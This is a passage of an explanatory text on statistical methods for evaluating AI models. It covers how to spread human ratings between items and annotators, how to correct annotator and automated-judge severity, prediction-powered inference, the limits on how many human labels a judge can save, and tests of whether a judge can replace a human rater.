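A developer also has to choose between rating more items and getting more ratings per item. Homan, Korn and colleagues (2026), in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, studied this choice for models that predict human ratings, such as how toxic people will find a comment. They used seven collections of human ratings to simulate one model whose predictions followed the same distribution as people's ratings, and a worse one whose predictions were shifted by a random amount on each item.

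With 1,000 items, a test based on the average absolute error needed at least 25 ratings per item to detect the better model. For many common measures, 5 to 10 ratings per item were not enough. These numbers depend heavily on how different the models are. On a collection of toxicity ratings, quadrupling the largest possible shift reduced the total ratings needed from 10,000 to 500.

Riley and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion for translations. With a fixed budget, rating many documents once gave more stable rankings than rating half as many twice. The two studies used different measures. When a developer averages scores over many items, noise in single ratings cancels, so rating new items is more useful than rating the same ones again. Absolute errors don't cancel, because errors in either direction count as positive.

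Suppose the noise in a single human rating has a standard deviation of 1 point. A model that predicts the true average exactly will miss a single rating by 0.80 points on average, and a model that is always half a point off will miss it by 0.90, so the two look almost equally good. When compared with the average of 100 ratings instead, they miss by 0.08 and 0.50 points on average, which makes it obvious which model is better.

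Neither study measures how many shared items an analyst needs to estimate one annotator's severity. Homan and colleagues treated the ratings as anonymous and independent across items, as if nobody rated more than one item. If 25 people each rate one reply, the analyst learns a lot about the reply but has only one score from each person. Estimating Ben's severity takes many scores from him.

In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) followed up by tracking who gave each rating. In one collection, the same people had rated comments in batches of 20. When the simulations kept these batches together, the number of ratings needed rose from 500 to 2,500 on four of eight measures. The researchers tested no budgets between 1,000 and 2,500, so the true increase may be smaller than fivefold. But an increase makes sense,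 because a person's habits affect every item in the batch.

### Spending 600 ratings

*With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) reports that human ratings at a 2019 language-processing conference most often used three annotators and 100 items, which makes 600 ratings for two models. In simulations with the high variance typical of most of the datasets examined, this design could reliably detect only differences of at least a fifth of the scale's range, or 1.2 points on a seven-point scale.

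A developer can allocate 600 ratings in several ways. The table assumes that τ is 0.5 and that each rating has noise with a standard deviation of 0.8. Both models answer the same prompts, and the quality of each reply varies by 0.7 points beyond what the prompt explains. In the last column, annotators can also prefer different models, and the gap they see between the two has a standard deviation of 0.3 across annotators.

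| Plan | Prompts compared | Standard error of A − B, constant severity | Standard error of A − B, differing preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three people rate A and three others rate B | 300 | 0.42 | 0.44 |
| Fifteen people rate A and fifteen others rate B | 300 | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| Three people rate A and three others rate B, with a severity correction | 180 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| The same three people rate every reply | 100 | 0.12 | 0.21 |
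| Six people each rate both replies to 50 prompts | 300 | 0.09 | 0.15 |
| Thirty people each rate both replies to 10 prompts | 300 | 0.09 | 0.10 |

The severity correction takes 240 of the 600 ratings. All six people rate the same 40 replies, half from each model, and the analyst uses those scores only to compare the two groups' severity. This reduces the standard error from 0.42 to 0.15, but balancing the assignment reduces it to 0.09 and takes no ratings away from the comparison. The developer has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of about 2.8 standard errors. If severity is constant, that difference is 1.2 points with separate groups of three and 0.24 points with a balanced assignment of all six people.

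After balancing the work, the developer can gain most from adding annotators if people are likely to prefer different models. *How to Evaluate a Summarizer* (2021) simulated studies with a fixed number of documents and judgements, and found that the chance of detecting a real difference fell sharply when only a few annotators took part. But thirty people take longer to train than six, and with 20 ratings from each, the developer has little chance of noticing who is careless.

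Correction is more useful when balance is impossible, for example because other people rated the old model months ago. Even then, the developer can have the current annotators rate some of the old model's replies alongside the new ones. OpenAI used a similar safeguard when it collected comparisons of summaries. Most batches included comparisons between a baseline model's summaries and human-written ones, so OpenAI could detect a shift in annotators' standards from a change in how often they preferred the human-written summaries.

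## Can a small human-rated set correct an automated judge?

A developer can treat an automated judge as one more annotator and estimate its severity from outputs that people have also scored. Unlike a person, the judge can score every output, so people need to rate only a sample. It can also score the same output many times at little cost, but its scoring can change suddenly when a new version comes out. A small human-rated sample can often correct the judge's average, but it can't fix a judge that ranks worse outputs above better ones.

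### Twelve judges scoring the same essays

Sunkavalli had twelve language models from Anthropic, Amazon, Meta and Qwen each score 977 Brazilian essays three times. Students had written the essays as practice for ENEM, the national school-leaving exam, and graders on practice websites had scored them from 0 to 1,000. Sunkavalli pre-registered the tests of severity, judge rankings and version changes, fixing the analysis before collecting the data. The experiments on calibration, pass marks and monitoring came afterwards, and the analysis of severity at different quality levels was exploratory, so those results need more caution.

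The judges' severities ranged from −30 points for Llama 3.3 70B, the only lenient one, to 189 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Yet all twelve judges' scores correlated with the human scores at between 0.47 and 0.56. A developer choosing by correlation would have slightly preferred Sonnet 4.6 (0.53) to Llama (0.50), without noticing that Sonnet scored the same essays 219 points lower.

Differences in severity between judges explained 16.7 per cent of the variance in scores, and their differing views of particular essays explained another 14.3 per cent. Repeated scoring by the same judge can reduce only the variation between that judge's scores for the same essay, which explained 7.8 per cent.

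Severity also depended on the instructions. Rewording the Portuguese rubric barely changed how the judges ranked by severity (Kendall correlation 0.89), but rewording a rubric for English essays changed the ranking much more (0.56).

Sunkavalli then tested whether removing severity changes which judges agree best with people. Sixteen pairs of judges swapped places in the ranking, but the largest reversal was 0.029 on weighted kappa, and chance could produce reversals of up to 0.107. This null result is weak evidence because the judges' kappas ranged only from 0.18 to 0.38 and the test could have missed any reversal smaller than about 0.11.

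### What 10, 30 and 100 human-scored essays achieved

Sunkavalli estimated each judge's severity from a few human-scored essays, corrected its scores on 400 others, and averaged the typical error over the judges.

| Correction | Human-scored essays | Typical error (points out of 1,000) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 191 |
| Offset | 10 | 167 |
| Offset | 30 | 162 |
| Offset | 100 | 160 |
| Fitted line | 100 | 154 |

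The first ten essays provided most of the improvement. If the differences left after a perfect offset have a standard deviation of σ, an offset estimated from n essays gives a typical error of:

**typical error = σ × √(1 + 1/n)**

With σ = 159, this formula gives 167, 162 and 160, which match the measured errors. Even with unlimited human scores, an offset-corrected judge would therefore be about 159 points off on a typical essay. Some of that error is noise in the human scores, since the collection has only one set of scores per essay. The rest is disagreement between the judge and the human raters about which essays are better.

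The remaining error matters most when essays are passed or failed on their scores. With a pass mark of 600, and taking the human scores as correct, Amazon's Nova Lite wrongly failed 56 per cent of all essays and wrongly passed 1 per cent. After its scores were corrected with an offset from 100 essays, it wrongly failed 10 per cent and wrongly passed 16 per cent. The judge was no longer harsh overall, but it still gave 26 per cent of essays the wrong result.

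Two trained people had scored every English essay in one set, and Sunkavalli used one person's scores as the standard. Uncorrected automated judges wrongly failed between 11 and 86 per cent of the essays, with a median of 66 per cent, compared with 4 per cent for the other person.

A single offset also assumes that the judge is equally strict on good and bad essays. On the Brazilian essays, the judges scored the weakest fifth an average of 62 points above the human scores and the strongest fifth 216 points below, but regression to the mean exaggerates this pattern. Sunkavalli checked for the pattern on the English essays by sorting them by one human rater's scores and measuring the judges' severity against the other rater's. In two of the four sets, all 11 available judges were still harsher on better essays. A third set showed no such pattern, and in the fourth it was reversed. A developer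 therefore has to check for the pattern on their own task, and may need a different correction at each quality level.

### Detecting a new version with 20 essays

Scores dropped by the 133 points mentioned earlier when Sonnet 4.6 replaced Sonnet 4.5. A school that switched versions between two year groups could mistake this for a decline in its students' writing. Estimating severity separately for each version from 100 essays removed the false decline on average, with a typical error of 6.6 points.

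Detecting a change takes fewer essays and no new human scores. The developer keeps a fixed set of essays, has both model versions score them, and tests whether the average difference is zero. With 20 essays, this test had at least an 86 per cent chance of detecting four of the five version changes that Sunkavalli studied. Detecting the fifth, a shift of 19 points between two versions of Claude Opus, took about 100 essays.

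The test works with so few essays because each essay serves as its own comparison. Suppose the score changes on individual essays have a standard deviation of 47 points, the lowest that Sunkavalli observed. With 20 essays, the standard error is 47/√20 = 10.5 points. A 19-point shift is then only 1.8 standard errors and is easy to miss, while a 133-point shift is obvious. The test can't show which version is closer to human judgement, so the developer still needs human scores to recalibrate.

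Agreement with people changed along with severity in four of the five cases, although Sunkavalli had predicted that an update could change severity without changing agreement. Monitoring agreement can therefore also reveal an update, but it needs more essays than monitoring severity and doesn't show how far severity moved.

### Correcting yes-or-no judgements

The formula that corrected Chloe's yes-or-no answers earlier also works for an automated judge. Rogan and Gladen published it in 1978 for medical screening tests. To derive it, let t be the true share of replies with a fault, c the judge's catch rate and f its false-yes rate. The judge flags a share c of the faulty replies and a share f of the others:

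**share flagged = c × t + f × (1 − t) = f + (c − f) × t**

Solving for t gives the correction:

**t = (share flagged − f) / (c − f)**

Suppose an automated judge reads 10,000 replies and flags 30 per cent for calling the user's task easy. People check another 200 replies, chosen at random, and find the fault in 40. The judge flags 32 of those 40 (c = 0.80) and 24 of the other 160 (f = 0.15). The corrected share is (0.30 − 0.15)/(0.80 − 0.15) = 23 per cent.

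An uncorrected judge also understates differences between models. If a new model's true rate of faulty replies is 10 percentage points lower than the old model's, the equation gives a measured drop of only 0.65 × 10 = 6.5 points.

### Adding the average difference

Prediction-powered inference corrects the average directly, without estimating either error rate:

**estimate = judge's average on all outputs + average of (human score − judge's score) on the human-rated ones**

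On a numerical scale, this correction is the severity offset applied to a model's average. For yes-or-no answers, yes counts as 1 and no as 0. In the example, people found the fault in 20 per cent of the 200 replies and the judge flagged it in 28 per cent, so the average difference is −8 points and the corrected estimate is 30 − 8 = 22 per cent.

With N outputs that only the judge scores and n that people also score, the variance is:

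**variance = variance of judge's scores / N + variance of (human − judge) / n**

The judge's 10,000 answers make the first term tiny. The second term depends on the 200 human checks, and it is small only if the judge and people usually agree.

A tuned version, often called PPI++, uses the judge only as much as its accuracy justifies:

**estimate = human average + λ × (judge's average on all outputs − judge's average on the human-rated ones)**

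Setting λ to 0 ignores the judge, and setting it to 1 gives the ordinary method. The λ that gives the estimate the lowest variance is the covariance of the human and judge scores, divided by the variance of the judge's scores and by 1 + n/N. Here that is 0.51, so the estimate is 20 + 0.51 × (30 − 28) = 21 per cent.

The table compares the methods. In the last column, the judge's error rates are the same, but the developer instead picks 100 faulty and 100 faultless replies for people to check.

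| Method | Estimate, random sample | Standard error (points) | Estimate, half-faulty sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 30% | 0.5 | 30% |
| Human labels alone | 20% | 2.8 | 50% |
| Rogan–Gladen | 23% | 4.1 | 23% |
| Prediction-powered inference | 22% | 2.8 | 32.5% |
| Tuned version | 21% | 2.3 | 39% |

With a random sample, Rogan–Gladen is less precise than using the 200 human labels alone, because it uses them only to estimate error rates and ignores the fact that 20 per cent of the sample had the fault. Ignoring the sample's fault rate also makes it the only correction that still works with the half-faulty sample. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee and colleagues recommend it when the human-rated set is old or hand-picked, because the share of good responses may since have changed.

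Rogan–Gladen assumes that the judge's error rates stay the same. If the new model's faults are harder to detect, the catch rate falls and the corrected estimate of the share of faulty outputs is too low. Lee and colleagues suggest estimating separate error rates for, say, short and long responses, but each group then needs enough human labels. If people label a fresh random sample of the outputs under evaluation, prediction-powered inference needs no assumption about how the judge errs. A developer who can collect such a sample should use the tuned version of that method.

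### With few labels

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that, with large random samples, the ordinary prediction-powered method never has a higher variance than Rogan–Gladen. They also prove that, with such samples, the best-tuned version has the lowest variance any standard method can reach for yes-or-no answers. In their simulations, people labelled 20, 100 or 200 of 2,000 items. Rogan–Gladen was noticeably biased with 20 labels. With so few labels, the estimated catch rate may rest on only a few faulty items, and if it is close to the false-yes rate, the formula divides by almost zero. When the judge was right only 60 per cent of the time, Rogan–Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as those of the tuned method.

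Chen and colleagues also used real votes from people choosing between Claude Opus 4 and another chatbot. They kept a random tenth of the votes for calibration, or 41 to 49 votes per pair of chatbots, and had GPT-4o-mini or GPT-5.2 judge the rest. The 90 per cent intervals for Claude's win rate averaged 76 to 96 percentage points wide with Rogan–Gladen, 35 to 44 with the ordinary prediction-powered method and 27 to 30 with the tuned one. The usual formula gives intervals of about 23 to 26 points from the calibration votes alone, so the automated judges apparently saved no human work.

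### How many human labels can a judge save?

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, worked out the most that any unbiased correction can gain from a yes-or-no judge, however many outputs the judge scores. If r is the correlation between the judge's answers and the human ones on the same outputs:

**largest gain = 1 / (1 − r²)**

In the example, r² is 0.34 and the limit is about 1.5, so 200 human labels can do the work of about 300.

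High agreement doesn't guarantee a high correlation, because a judge that always gives the most common answer can often agree with people, as Ben did when he answered no to everything. Dorner and colleagues prove that when the judge is right at least half the time but no more often than the model it is judging, r² is at most 0.5, so the judge can at best halve the number of human labels needed.

In tests on multiple-choice questions and chatbot replies, the gain exceeded a factor of two only when leading models of the time judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. The limit of two doesn't apply where checking an answer is much easier than producing one. The limit matters most for new models, because a developer often has no better model to use as the judge.

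### Why an offset cannot repair a wrong ordering

Adding the same number to two scores never changes which is higher. If a judge gives a vague reply a 6 and a better one a 5, adding 2 makes them 8 and 7, so the vague reply still ranks higher. Adjusting the scores with a fitted line also preserves their order if the slope is positive.

An automated judge can reverse the ranking of models. Suppose a developer uses a judge's answers as the key for a test of 100 yes-or-no questions, but only 80 of those answers are right. Models A and B both answer those 80 questions correctly. Of the other 20, A gets 5 right and B gets 15, so their true scores are 85 and 95. But on those 20 questions, every correct answer contradicts the key and every wrong answer matches it, so the key gives A a score of 95 and B a score of 85. Dorner and colleagues prove that this reversal always happens on two-answer questions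 if every model is right wherever the judge is.

Suppose an automated judge ranks model A above model B, but on average scores A 10 points too high and B 10 points too low. Applying the same correction to both models' scores would leave A ahead. Subtracting 10 from A's scores and adding 10 to B's would restore the true averages, but people would have to label a sample of each model's answers to find those corrections.

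A judge's errors can also differ between groups of texts. In *Are generative AI text annotations systematically biased?*, Stolwijk, Boukes and Trilling (2025) combined four language models with various prompts to label 2,459 YouTube comments as rational or not. Sixteen of the combinations had an accuracy of 0.84 or 0.85, but all except four gave a share of rational comments that differed significantly from the human coders' share. The human labels did not differ significantly between comments on satirical videos and comments on other videos, but every combination labeled more comments as rational under the satirical videos.

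Picking the combination with the highest F1 score, a measure of accuracy, did not reduce this bias, and for rationality the combinations with higher F1 scores were more biased. Using several models wouldn't have solved the problem either, because on the harder comments the models' ratings agreed more with one another than with people's. A developer comparing two groups of outputs should therefore have people label a sample from each group and correct each group's ratings separately.

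When a judge directly chooses the better of two outputs, there is no severity to remove. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether language models could tell which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers preferred. The researchers discussed their disagreements before revising their scores, and the benchmark kept only pairs on which they reported strong confidence. On these 92 pairs, human agreement was an estimated 77 per cent, while the best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' choice on 60 per cent. The 95 per cent interval for the model's result is about 50 to 69 per cent, so even that model may have done little better than guessing.

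### Can a judge replace a person?

A developer may want to know whether an automated judge is as good as another human annotator, rather than correct its ratings. The Alternative Annotator Test (2025) leaves out one person at a time and checks whether the judge agrees with the remaining people about as well as that person does. The Statistical Turing Test (2025) replaces all of one person's ratings with the judge's and checks whether agreement in the group stays about the same, so a judge can fail for raising agreement. Both tests need the same people to rate every item, which rarely happens in crowdsourced projects.

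Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *ALTRA-TEST*, removed that requirement in a test they published in November:

1. Draw a bootstrap sample of items and take three human ratings for each.
2. Make a copy of the data in which the model's rating replaces one of the three.
3. Calculate Krippendorff's alpha for both versions.
4. Repeat this several hundred times. The model passes if, in at least 95 per cent of the repeats, the loss of agreement is smaller than a set margin.

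The margin is a tenth of the human disagreement, or 0.1 × (1 − alpha). If the human raters' alpha is 0.60, the alpha with the model must stay above 0.56.

In simulations with known correct answers, models that were more accurate than people passed the test 88 per cent of the time with 100 items and 98 per cent with 200. Less accurate models passed less than 5 per cent of the time. On 20 real datasets, 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset passed, or 95 when each model used its best prompt. On one image dataset with known correct labels, 8 of the 9 combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as people passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did.

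Omar and colleagues report that about 100 items are often enough on real data too. That figure is probably optimistic, because it covers only models that passed with 300 items and uses the smallest number of items with which each passed.

The result also depends on how much the human annotators agree with each other. When their agreement, measured by alpha, is below 0.1, even a model that answers at random can pass, so Omar and colleagues advise using the test only when alpha is at least 0.2. A model can also pass by matching the majority. On the DICES safety ratings, four models passed when the researchers pooled all the annotators, but only Gemma 3 12B also passed within each of 13 demographic groups, while the other three failed among Latino annotators.

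Passing the test supports using the model as one of three annotators. It is weaker evidence for replacing all three, because the model's severity would then shift the average by its full amount instead of a third of it. A model can also fail only because it is stricter than the human annotators, since a constant difference between its scores and theirs lowers alpha. Before rejecting such a model, a developer can estimate its severity on one set of human-rated items, correct its scores, and run the test on another set.
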